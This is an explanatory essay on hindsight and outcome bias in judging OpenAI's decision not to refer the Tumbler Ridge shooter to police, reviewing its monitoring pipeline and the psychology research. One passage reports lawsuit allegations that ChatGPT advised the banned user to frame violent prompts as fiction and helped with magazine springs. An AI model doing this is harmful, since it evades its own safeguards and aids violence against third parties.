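# Hindsight Bias in Judging AI Monitoring Thresholds After a Catastrophe

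## What is a monitoring threshold, and what happened in the Tumbler Ridge case?

A monitoring threshold is the strength of evidence at which a monitoring system, or the people who review its output, take a given action. Companies that run AI chatbots set several of them. Software scans conversations for signs of dangerous use and automatically flags accounts or conversations for further review. Staff then decide whether to close the account and, much more rarely, whether to make a referral, which means reporting the user to the police on the company's own initiative. A company that requires little evidence for a referral will report many people who would never have hurt anyone, but one that requires a lot will sometimes fail to report someone who goes on to kill.

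People who later judge a decision not to report a user know what happened next, and that knowledge changes how the earlier evidence looks to them. This became a public problem in February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had banned her account eight months earlier over violent content and chosen not to tell the police.

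### From the flag to the courtroom

OpenAI has confirmed that its automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the review in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's usage policy and whether it warranted a referral. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policy but made no referral because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

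The evidence for the debate inside the company comes from press reporting. The Decoder's article *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Van Rootselaar had described gun violence scenarios over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some saw the messages as warning signs of real violence and urged senior management to call the police, but management decided against it. O'Leary did not mention this debate in her letter.

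The people suing OpenAI allege that its Intelligence and Investigations Team, a unit of threat-assessment and counterterrorism professionals, urged the company to report the account, according to ABC News in *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). They also allege that the company rejected the recommendation twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation, according to EconoTimes in *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that motive and says that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no part in the decision. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

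After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. O'Leary wrote that the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police. Information about what happened on that account comes mainly from the lawsuits. According to ABC News, the plaintiffs say that she told ChatGPT about the ban and that it advised her to present violent prompts as fiction. They also say that ChatGPT helped her with the springs of a 3D-printed 35-round magazine, and that it sent her its last message on the day of the attack, in a chat titled "School Shooting Timing".

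OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs have quoted selectively. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), described the company's motion to dismiss the suits after an unredacted version appeared on 7 December. In the motion, OpenAI counts more than 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. It also says that her use fell by over 90 per cent after she responded to a series of safety messages by complaining that she disliked the new version. Whatever weight a court gives these figures, chats on the second account are not evidence for or against the decision of June 2025, because they had not been written yet. They are relevant to a separate safeguard, the detection of returning users.

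On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant and wounded 27 people before killing herself.

Others also had information about Van Rootselaar before the attack. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town, said afterward that officers had visited her family home several times over mental-health concerns, and that they had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. The officers and OpenAI's reviewers could not see each other's information. According to The Decoder, she had also allegedly used the gaming platform Roblox to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she exchanged messages with Van Rootselaar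 for months and agreed not to call the police.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP once it learned of the attack. The Wall Street Journal then published its story about the staff debate. Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. In April Altman apologised for the failure to alert the police. Survivors, bereaved families and the government of British Columbia have sued for negligence. A federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled in those suits on 3 December that most of the chats should become public, with redactions for tactical advice and weapons guidance (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Complaints that quote the chats at length came out on 8 December.

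### What the reviewers had in front of them

The unsealed complaints show a good deal about what Van Rootselaar wrote, but much less about what OpenAI's reviewers read in June 2025. Any fair verdict on the reviewers depends on what they read.

One exchange certainly predates the ban. In spring 2025, according to court documents reported by Johnson (2026) in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, she told ChatGPT, "Honestly I think about doing harm or like, a mass casualty attack". When the chatbot replied that dark thoughts without any intention to act were common, she objected that she enjoyed them. "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't," she wrote. These messages were presumably in the first account's history when the reviewers opened it. It is not known whether anyone scrolled back to them or whether the system showed the reviewers only the June gun scenarios.

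In other, more alarming exchanges, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms and enjoyed playing with explosives. She asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, a large shopping centre in Alberta, and later wrote that she was going to do it. She also discussed a Calgary high-rise as a target. Johnson does not date these conversations, which makes the reviewers' decision harder to judge. If the mall exchange took place before the ban and the reviewers read it, they had a named target, a stated intention and a claim of access to weapons. It is hard to see how such a threat could fall short of "credible", though whether it was "imminent" would still be open to argument. If the exchange took place on the second account, it has no bearing on their decision. At least one of the quoted conversations, in which she asked whether people would idolise her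 as a female shooter, dates from after the ban, about six months before the attack.

The public record shows only that the reviewers dealt with an account on which a user had described gun violence over several days, that the same user had earlier confessed to enjoying thoughts of mass murder, and that some employees found the June messages worrying enough to call for the police. The complaints quote passages that lawyers picked, after the killings, from a very long record. In its motion, OpenAI counts more than 10,000 messages that mention neither the school nor any plaintiff. That figure is a limited defense, since a person can plan a massacre without naming the school, but it gives a sense of how much other material surrounded the passages now in the news.

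### How OpenAI's review pipeline works

OpenAI published its fullest description of the process, *Our commitment to community safety*, in April 2026. The order of events in June 2025 is consistent with that description, but the company has not said whether every stage existed in the same form then.

1. **Automated flag.** Software analyses what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of a file with those of known harmful files. The threshold here is whatever level of suspicion triggers the flag.
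2. **Human review.** Trained staff read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or escalate it. For a ban, the threshold is a breach serious enough for OpenAI to revoke access.
3. **Deeper investigation.** Cases with "indicators of potentially serious, real-world harm" go to investigators, who rate the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI reserves this stage for a limited subset of cases.
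4. **Referral.** OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

Each step therefore has its own threshold, and the company can change one without changing the others. O'Leary's letter also separates them, with one commitment on the referral criteria and another on periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

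Referral is partly a matter of a higher threshold than a ban, but it also requires a different kind of judgment. A ban depends mostly on what a user has already done on the platform, whereas a referral depends on a forecast of what the user will do elsewhere. Reviewers can decide on a ban by comparing the messages with the policy. Van Rootselaar's messages could clearly break the rules on violent content and still leave reviewers very unsure whether she would commit gun violence. A ban without a referral is therefore not inherently contradictory, though it often seems so afterwards.

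The early thresholds also limit what the later ones can do. Reviewers can refer only the accounts that reach them, and how many do depends on how easily the software raises a flag. Reviewers also have limited time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it is assigned to go through. A more sensitive flag would send that group more accounts and leave less time for each. Even the broadest referral rule would have done nothing about the second account unless a person or software had first picked it out.

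### When the referral test changed

OpenAI has worded its test for referral in several ways. Between the ban and the attack it told the public, in *helping people when they need it most*, a post from late August 2025, that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The later versions look like this beside it:

| Period | Wording of the test |
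|---|---|
| June 2025, as OpenAI described it after the attack | "credible and imminent planning" (O’Leary); "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" (a spokeswoman, in The Decoder) |
| Late August 2025 | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (OpenAI) |
| 26 February 2026 | "imminent and credible risk", with more flexible criteria for recognising it (O’Leary) |
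| 28 April 2026 | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with the same flexibility (OpenAI) |

The main wording of the threshold has hardly changed. Every version includes the word "imminent". The phrase "serious physical" was gone by April, which may or may not matter in practice. The criteria loosened mainly in what counts as proof. O'Leary explained that under the newer criteria, reviewers can find a potential risk of imminent violence even if the user never tells ChatGPT whom they plan to attack, how or when. Reviewers therefore don't need to find a plan in the text and can infer risk from other signs, such as a user's evident pleasure in the idea of killing.

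O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account under the new protocol "if it were discovered today". Her chronology does not fully support the inference that the company changed its rule because of the deaths. In her letter, dated 16 days after the attack, she wrote that the company had changed its referral protocol "over the past several months" and that "several months ago" it had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to help refine the criteria. The work with the experts, and on the plain reading at least some of the changes, therefore came before the attack.

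The public evidence indicates that OpenAI was revising its criteria before the killings on 10 February, but not how far the revision had got or whether the decisive change had been made. O'Leary dated the consultation only to "several months ago" and did not say when reviewers began to apply the more flexible criteria. She also credited the new answer to "continued learnings", which could include what the company learned in the two weeks after the killings.

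The gap matters because each possibility points to a different fault. If the criteria that would have caught the account were already in force by, say, December 2025, then OpenAI had a rule that called for referring Van Rootselaar to the police, and its fault was failing to recheck an account it had banned six months earlier. If the criteria took effect only after the attack, then OpenAI rewrote them with this case in mind, the one it most wished it had caught.

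### Four possible results

Any threshold sorts people into two groups, those on whom the company acts and those on whom it does not. Some members of each group would go on to cause the harm and some would not, which gives four possible results:

| | The person would go on to cause the harm | The person would not |
|---|---|---|
| **The company acts** | Correct catch | False alarm |
| **The company does not act** | Miss | Correct pass |

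Tumbler Ridge was a miss at the referral threshold, because OpenAI had not contacted the police before the harm occurred. At the other two thresholds it was a correct catch, since the automated system flagged the first account and reviewers banned it. It is unclear whether a referral would have helped. A referral in June 2025 would have put the chats before a police force that already knew the household. That might have prevented the harm, or officers might have made one more visit and taken no further action.

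Some of these results are much easier to see than others. In a correct pass, a user writes something gruesome for a horror story, a reviewer closes the file, and the user never learns that a stranger read it. A false alarm can be very bad for the person reported, who may find police at the door over a fantasy, but that person has little reason to publicise the episode and the company has none. If the police step in after a correct catch and no attack follows, the file looks exactly like a false alarm, since in both cases a company reported someone and nobody died, so no one can identify the people whose lives the referral saved.

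A miss, by contrast, has identifiable victims, and an inquiry or lawsuit then brings out the records. Corley unsealed Van Rootselaar's chats because Van Rootselaar killed people. No judge will order the release of chats by users who wrote similar things in June 2025 and hurt no one, although an outsider would need those chats to tell whether hers stood out. The public therefore gets detailed records of misses and has to guess at the other three cells of the table.

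### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know a decision's outcome to overestimate how likely or foreseeable that outcome was when the decision was made.

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the decision-maker had the same information. It can distort the judgment of someone who correctly estimates how likely that result was.

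Take a couple who plan an outdoor wedding. The forecast gives a ten per cent chance of rain, they decide against paying for a tent, and it pours. One guest says that anybody could have seen the rain coming. That is hindsight bias, because the guest has turned ten per cent into something near certainty. Another guest agrees that ten per cent was the right figure and calls the couple foolish anyway, though on a dry day the same guest would have praised them for saving the money. That is outcome bias. (A third guest, who said in the spring that a ten per cent risk of soaking a hundred people justified the price of a tent, has neither bias and may well be right.)

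The employees who urged OpenAI to call the police in June 2025 made a foresight judgement, one that rests only on the information available at the time of the decision. Knowledge of the killings cannot have influenced them, so their dissent is some of the best evidence against the company's decision. How strong that evidence is depends on how often staff urged referrals for users who then did nothing, a figure OpenAI has not published. Management overruled a rare and specific warning about Van Rootselaar if staff almost never did this, but only one of many if they did it every week.

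O'Leary's assurance that the company would refer the same account today has the opposite weakness. The people who reached that answer in February 2026 were applying new criteria, and they also knew what the account's owner had done.

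## How does knowing the outcome change our judgement of a decision?

To measure how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement, researchers need to compare people who know it with similar people who don't. After a famous catastrophe, it is hard to find people who don't know the outcome. Psychologists avoided this problem by using events that were unknown to their participants and telling many participants a false outcome.

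In *Hindsight bias*, a short note on his early work, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff traces his research to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter showed how people who knew about the attack blamed the naval commander for missing signals that were buried in noise. Fischhoff wanted tasks that would show this bias clearly and separate it from what people can properly learn from an outcome.

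### One war with four endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One described the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and the country suited their raiding tactics. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The students then saw four possible results of the war.

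Fischhoff sorted the students at random into five groups. One group read the passage alone. Each of the others read it with an extra sentence at the end, which presented one of the four results as what had really happened. Only one of those sentences was true. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been in the light of the passage, in percentages adding up to 100. The English-speaking students, 20 to a group, gave these average estimates:

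| Result of the war | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this result happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who had read, falsely, that the Gurkhas won rated a Gurkha victory as nearly twice as likely as students who had read no ending did.

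Fischhoff ran the same design six times, using the Gurkha war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. That made 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In every one, students who had been told an outcome rated it as more probable than students who had not, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Only about 2 per cent of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", and "creeping" is apt because most of the students still thought that things could have gone differently.

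People who know the outcome may be right to give a higher estimate, because they can learn something about a situation from how it ended. Nobody can work out the correct odds of a Gurkha victory in 1814, so Fischhoff set a task that does have a right answer. He told 80 more students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The right answer was whatever people who weren't told an ending said. On average, the 80 students overshot it by 9.2 points. That is not reliably different from the 10.8 points in the original experiment, so telling students to ignore the ending made almost no difference.

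In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for the reported outcome than those who had not. Anyone who now judges OpenAI's reviewers faces a similar task, because they must work out how the evidence looked to people who did not know the outcome. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the original paper, attributes the bias to people not realising how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world.

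In the experiment on ignoring the ending, Fischhoff reused the answers of students from the first experiment instead of recruiting a new comparison group, which weakens the result. The well-known Gurkha passage also showed almost no effect. Students who were trying to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8 per cent, compared with 29.4 per cent from students who had read no ending. For two of the other three outcomes, their estimates were slightly lower than the comparison group's. Fischhoff could find no explanation for this except sampling error. The effect in that experiment comes mostly from the other three passages. The experiment on guessing other students' answers had its own comparison group and found a similar average effect, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

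### Misremembering one's own forecast

People who made a forecast can compare it with the result if they remember the forecast correctly. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this with President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before each trip, Israeli students estimated the chances of fifteen possible events, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, without being told there would be a follow-up. The researchers asked some students two weeks later, and others several months later, to fill in the form again with the same numbers. Students who had forgotten a number were to give the one they would have given before the trip. They then marked which events they believed had happened.

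For events that they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher chances than they really had. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months. By the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had originally given an event a 40 per cent chance would typically remember giving about 69 per cent if they believed it had happened, and about 32 per cent if they did not.

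The effect was much weaker for events that had not happened. Only 57 per cent of students leaned in the expected direction, barely above chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may take less notice of things that fail to occur. If so, a reviewer on a monitoring team who worried about a user who then killed people will remember having worried a lot, but may not revise their memory of the many users who worried colleagues and then did nothing.

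Misremembering forecasts also hides how often people were surprised. Students believed that about one in ten of the events they had given no chance had happened, but in their remembered forecasts such surprises almost disappeared. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of a person who gave an event a 30 per cent chance but remembers giving it 50. That person may resolve to be ready for 50 per cent events in future, and will then be surprised again by another 30 per cent event.

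The finding applies to the OpenAI employees who argued for a referral in June 2025. They now recall their dissent knowing the outcome, which they didn't know when they dissented. A message one of them wrote at the time is therefore better evidence of how alarmed that person was than anything he or she says in a deposition now. The same is true of managers who remember the case as an ordinary one.

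### Three different claims in "I knew it all along"

Researchers used to treat hindsight bias as one thing, whichever way they measured it. Blank, Nestler and colleagues, in *How many hindsight biases are there?* (2008), argued from studies of political elections that there are three, and that they are partly independent of each other. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field, attach a phrase to each:

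- **Memory distortion** ("I said it would happen") is a false memory of one's own earlier forecast, as with the Nixon trips.
- **Inevitability** ("It had to happen") is a belief about the world, namely that given the circumstances no other outcome was possible. Blank and colleagues speak of necessity.
- **Foreseeability** ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about what a person knew or could have known.

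Roese and Vohs propose a hierarchy in which the belief that an event was foreseeable builds on the belief that it was inevitable. A person who thinks an event was foreseeable will tend to think it was inevitable too, but someone who thinks it was inevitable need not think it was foreseeable. Roese and Vohs admit that there is little evidence for this hierarchy.

The three claims have different consequences for blame. Most people who read about Tumbler Ridge had never made a forecast about Van Rootselaar, so they have none to misremember. They can still come to feel that the attack was bound to happen. That belief alone would tend to excuse OpenAI, since a call to the police could not have stopped an inevitable attack. To blame OpenAI, people must also believe that the reviewers could have foreseen it. Fischhoff's students took this extra step when they credited other students with insights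 that they themselves had got from knowing the outcome.

### How the ending gets into the evidence

Besides estimating probabilities, Fischhoff's students rated how relevant each statement in the passage was to the war's result, on a scale from one to seven. Hebrew-speaking students who weren't told how the war ended gave the statement about officers learning caution after sharp reverses an average of 4.28. Students who had read of a British victory gave it 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. Someone who believes that the British won can explain the victory by what their officers learned, but that learning hardly matters to someone who believes that they lost.

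Van Rootselaar said that she sometimes thought about doing bad things but hadn't done them. A reader who knows about the killings will probably focus on the thoughts, but a reviewer who didn't know about them had as much reason to focus on her statement that she hadn't acted.

Roese and Vohs describe the memory process behind such shifts as knowledge updating. When people learn an outcome, they connect it with what they already know. This strengthens their memory of facts that fit the outcome, but not of facts that don't. Sometimes it also changes what they remember. Roese and Vohs cite an experiment by Carli (1999), in which people read an account of a romantic encounter and some also read that it ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered details of the encounter in ways that matched the rape, while the others remembered something more like an ordinary date. So a person who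 sincerely tries to recall what was known at the time may have a memory that learning the outcome has already changed.

People also look for a causal story, and the better the story, the stronger the bias. Roese and Vohs draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who pointed out that people looking forward can see that many causes may lead to many different results. Looking back, they focus on the one result that occurred and trace a path to it. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze from the exit, where the route looks obvious and the solver never meets the wrong turns that would have trapped someone starting at the entrance. A legal complaint that lists a killer's messages in order, ending with the attack, puts its readers in the same position.

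Imagining how things could have gone otherwise can weaken or strengthen hindsight bias, depending on what people imagine. According to Roese and Vohs, thinking only that another outcome was possible tends to weaken the bias. Thinking of one particular act that would have changed everything can strengthen it, because people then explain the outcome by the missing act. "If OpenAI had phoned the police, those children would be alive" is a thought of this kind. Although it implies that the attack was avoidable, it substitutes a single cause for several (the police visits, the returned guns, the second account) and makes the whole sequence look easier to predict.

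Finally, when an outcome is easy to explain, people mistake that ease for certainty. In a series of experiments that Roese and Vohs review, participants who had to give two explanations of what had happened showed more hindsight bias than those who had to give ten. Ten explanations are hard to think of, and people seem to take that difficulty as a sign that the outcome was not so obvious. The effect went away when the researchers encouraged participants to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, like the lighting in the room.

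How these processes fit together is still unsettled. Blank and Nestler compare three competing models in *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*. Two deal with memory and exist as computer simulations, and the third deals with probability judgements like those about the Gurkha war. This division makes sense if misremembering a forecast and overestimating a probability are partly separate errors.

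### When the odds are fixed and the verdict still moves

Everything above concerns how likely an event looks afterwards. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked whether a bad result lowers people's opinion of a decision even when they are given the correct odds.

They gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania a set of medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up work he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

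Without the operation, the man can expect to live ten more years, in pain. If he survives it, he can expect fifteen years without the pain. His chance of surviving is 92 per cent, so the operation gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years on average, a gain of 3.8 years plus the relief from pain. But he also has an 8 per cent chance of dying at once. (Baron and Hershey chose that figure after a pilot study because it made the decision look difficult.) A sensible physician could go ahead, though a cautious person could refuse. All of this could be calculated before the operation, and the man's death during it does not change the calculation.

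The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3, for clearly correct, down to −3, for incorrect and inexcusable. The physician's thinking was rated 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, at widely separated points in the questionnaire, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, across seven pairs of cases like this one, the version with the good result scored 0.70 higher on average.

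Baron and Hershey distinguish two ways an outcome can affect how people judge a decision. The first is through hindsight bias. If the man's death makes the 8 per cent risk feel like 30 per cent, the physician will seem reckless for accepting it, and hindsight bias alone would explain the harsher judgement. Stating the risk in the vignette is meant to prevent this. In the second, the outcome affects the judgement directly, as when a person accepts the figure of 8 per cent but still rates the physician lower because the man died.

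The students may not have accepted the figure, perhaps because they suspected that the physician knew or should have known something about this particular patient. Baron and Hershey concede this possibility, but they ran other experiments that make it less plausible. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. A fair roulette wheel decides the gamble, so nobody can have inside information about the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost. Their ratings of the safe choice also depended on how the gamble would have turned out. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although the man received $200 in both cases.

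Another experiment showed that outcomes affect trust as well as ratings. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a class on decision-making how willing they were to let a fellow student choose card decks for them. In one version, the fellow student drew from a deck of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Drawing a red card won $20. When both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose again and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the student who lost had reasoned better, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch to the ordinary one, while a red card is a reason to stay.

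Baron and Hershey offer several explanations for why the bias remains when the odds are known. The simplest is that people overuse a good rule. When we know little about how somebody decided, a bad result is a reasonable hint that they decided badly, but we keep applying the rule even when we know everything the decider knew. Another is that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. When students rated the importance of various arguments, the expected pattern appeared for physicians' decisions about surgery but not for patients' decisions or decisions about diagnostic tests, so this can be only part of the explanation. A few students also seemed to treat luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

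### Do people think that outcomes should count?

Twenty students is a very small sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. This is closer to real life, where people see only the outcome that occurred and have no earlier answer to stay consistent with. When the physician made the decision, participants rated it 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient decided for himself, they rated it 1.76 and 0.90.

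Most of the approval disappeared when the decision ended in death, but the average rating stayed on the "correct" side of zero. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither they nor Baron and Hershey included a group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell how much the death lowered the ratings and how much the success raised them.

The replication differs from the original in whether participants thought outcomes should affect their ratings, and this difference deserves more attention than the scores. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the outcome should matter. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway, which makes it look like a mistake people would correct if they noticed it. Aiyer and colleagues asked a similar question of a much larger and more varied sample, and most people said outcomes should count. Only 44 said they should not. Those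 44 also gave higher ratings after a success, though with so few people the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

For most of those participants, then, judging by results seems to be more a principle than a mistake. Baron and Hershey would reply that the principle is wrong, at least when the judge has all the information the decider had, and the roulette example supports their case well. But if a defender of OpenAI objects that "you are only saying this because people died", a critic who holds this principle may simply agree. That critic has not misjudged any probability, and a lesson about hindsight bias will not change their mind.

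### How large are the effects?

Researchers usually report these effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A *d* of zero means the two averages are the same.

Two reviews have pooled the older studies of hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, described the overall effect as small, at a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, reported a *d* of 0.39. The two results are similar, because a correlation of 0.17 converts to a *d* of about 0.35 when the two groups are equal in size. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 per cent of the people who don't, compared with 50 per cent if knowing the outcome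 made no difference.

Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated Fischhoff's experiment on ignoring the outcome and found a clearly larger effect than the pooled averages. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on forward-looking judgements. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists that replication as a success in its entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

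| Source | Bias | Evidence | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | Hindsight | 122 studies | about 0.35 |
| Guilbault and colleagues | Hindsight | 95 studies | 0.39 |
| Chen and colleagues, 1975 experiment | Hindsight | 890 people | 0.60 |
| Chen and colleagues, 1977 experiment | Hindsight | 608 people | 0.40 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decides | Outcome | 347 people | 0.77 |
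| Aiyer and colleagues, physician decides | Outcome | 345 people | 1.10 |

The table doesn't allow a fair comparison between outcome bias and hindsight bias, though it makes outcome bias look two or three times as strong. Hindsight studies typically compare people who know an outcome with people who don't. Aiyer and colleagues compared people who had heard of a success with people who had heard of a death, which should produce a larger difference than comparing either group with people who had heard no outcome. Their figures also come from a single vignette.

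FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the 1975 study, by Chen and colleagues, and two failed ones, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025). Both failed replications added questions about symptoms of depression to the same experiment, and their descriptions are so similar that they may report the same data. One or two null results do not outweigh about a hundred studies and a successful replication with 890 people, but they fit with Fischhoff's own trouble with the Gurkha passage and suggest that the effect of a given story on a given audience is less reliable than the averages imply.

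The size of the effect also depends on the type of question. Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories. The pooled average of 0.39 is therefore probably a little high for judgements about a monitoring threshold, which are judgements about a case history.

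### What makes the effects larger or smaller

In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an outcome had happened raised their estimates of its probability most when the outcome had seemed unlikely to a comparison group who weren't told. Some of this could be a statistical artefact, because if the comparison group happened to underrate an outcome, the starting figure would be too low and the rise would look larger. In later work that Roese and Vohs review, a surprising outcome increased hindsight bias only if people found an explanation for it. A mass shooting in a small town is very surprising, and a file of violent chats provides a ready explanation.

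It is hard to say how strong the bias is for very rare events. The least likely outcome in Fischhoff's first experiment started at 6.3 per cent, and the chance that a flagged user will commit murder may be far lower. Suppose a careful reviewer in June 2025 would have put it at 1 per cent. On average, telling Fischhoff's subjects that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. That would raise 1 per cent to about 2, which would hardly change anyone's mind about calling the police. But it also added about 11 percentage points on average, which would raise 1 per cent to 12 and might well change the decision. Both descriptions fit the experiments, so we can't tell from them which one holds for very rare events.

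Guilbault and colleagues found more hindsight bias in studies with neutral outcomes than in studies with good or bad ones. Roese and Vohs cite several studies in which people showed less hindsight bias after a bad outcome than after a good one, and several others in which they showed more. For instance, Israelis who had supported Benjamin Netanyahu in the 1999 election showed more hindsight bias after his defeat than Israelis who had opposed him.

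One way to reconcile the studies is to separate people who had control over the outcome from bystanders. People responsible for a failure protect themselves by saying that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders have no blame to avoid and are flattered to think they knew. If that is right, managers who decided against a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case will remember the signs as less clear than they were, and the public will see them as clearer. Averaging the two accounts would not reliably recover how the evidence looked in June 2025, because the two errors may differ in size.

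Baron and Hershey cite an experiment by Walster (1966), whose participants held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. They note that this isn't quite outcome bias, because people may reasonably punish a driver more for worse harm without thinking the decision was any worse. By contrast, Aiyer and colleagues' participants held the decision-maker *more* responsible after the successful operation than after the fatal one. "Responsible" may mean credit in one setting and blame in the other. Neither experiment shows whether eight deaths distort a judgement of decision quality more than one death would.

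The outcome affected people's ratings of the decision more when the physician chose the operation than when the patient did. People rated physician and patient about equally after a success, but they rated the physician more harshly after a death. OpenAI's reviewers were in a position more like the physician's, since they took a risk on behalf of people who had no say in it. The analogy is imperfect, because a patient stands to gain from an operation, whereas the people of Tumbler Ridge gained nothing from OpenAI's decision to stay silent.

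Evidence on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a smaller effect among people who were familiar with the task. Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more tightly according to Roese and Vohs, found no relation. Experts should have some advantage because they make better forecasts and may remember them better. But they are also quicker to see how one event led to another, and a fluent causal explanation contributes to the bias.

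## What happens when doctors review care that ended badly?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public, judging matters outside their own work. Courts and inquiries usually rely on experts, so it matters whether experts judge cases in their own field any better. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in medicine. When a patient dies or is harmed, other doctors read the notes and decide whether the care was good enough, and they nearly always know how the case ended. *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement* (Te, 2022) reports that the United Kingdom mandates such reviews and many other high-income countries endorse them.

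### The same anaesthetic with a worse injury

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where the patient had been injured, some temporarily and others permanently. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent injury became temporary.

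The researchers divided the originals and twins at random into two sets, so each anaesthesiologist saw only one version of a case. The anaesthesiologists, who did not know what the study was about, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice.

The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the version with the worse injury got significantly harsher ratings.

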